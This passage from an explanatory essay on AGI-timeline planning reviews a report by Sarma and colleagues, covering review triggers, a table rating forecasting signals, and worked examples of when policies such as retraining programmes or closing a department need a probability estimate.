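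Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make planners reconsider. They suggest that anyone who assumes AGI is far off should think again if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it has automated more than half of AI research. The first might happen soon, since at METR's rates a horizon of one working week would double to two weeks in three to six months. But planners who adopt this trigger would first have to decide how often the AI must succeed.

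They warn against making such triggers automatic, because AI has already passed professional exams and many other remarkable milestones, and none of them dramatically changed policy. People tend to dispute a milestone's importance once AI reaches it, and the right response may depend on things that nobody foresaw. A government could still commit now to a review without deciding its conclusions in advance. For example, it could require a named group of officials to meet within a month of the event and publish what they conclude.

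They also rate the signals that planners might watch:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | AGI needs compute but may need other things too |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational, and investors may spend too much or too little |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters may be unrepresentative |
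| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if developers change their methods |
| Specific predicted years | Low | They have no track record and depend heavily on assumptions |
| Forecasts of GDP and employment | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The low rating for specific years is sensible, but the high ratings for investment and for earlier forecasts are more questionable, because the two may not be independent. Investors read AGI forecasts, and forecasters count investment as evidence that AGI is coming. If each group becomes more optimistic because the other has, we may be counting one signal twice. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same mistakes.

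They also disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of their report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that don't exist, so each co-author checked every reference. They found no sign that the models' errors had biased the analysis in a particular direction. The report is still a useful guide to what people have written about AGI forecasts, but its ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements.

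### When a plan needs a date

A plan doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive if it is worth carrying out whenever that happens and there is little to gain by delaying it. The hospital's security repair is an example. Sarma and colleagues put technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems in this group.

Other plans can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should change when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a danger even before its developer releases it. Governments can mostly base employment policy on actual changes in jobs and wages. Waiting works only if they can act quickly enough once the evidence appears.

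Deciding when to start a slow investment therefore requires at least a rough forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up. Suppose a retraining programme takes four years to build and large job losses begin a year after AGI. Under the invented forecast above, a government that starts at the end of 2027 has a 50% chance of being ready in time. To have an 80% chance, it would have had to start at the end of 2025. If it waited for job losses to appear before starting, workers would be without the programme for four years.

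A government also has to decide how much to spend on preparing for an early date. One argument is that it should spend heavily, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that money spent on unlikely scenarios can't be spent on present problems, and that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. Without an estimate of how likely an early date is, the argument for heavy spending could justify almost any amount. Ord sees the opposite danger, that ministers will respond to uncertainty by choosing whichever plausible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

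Decisions that are hard to reverse also need a probability. Suppose a university loses £2 million a year on its translation department and expects AGI to make the department unnecessary. Closing it now would save £8 million over the next four years, but if the university still needed translators after that, rebuilding would cost £30 million. Closing the department saves money on average only if the chance of needing it again is below about 27%. A university that thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within four years, by the end of 2030, should therefore probably keep the department open for now.
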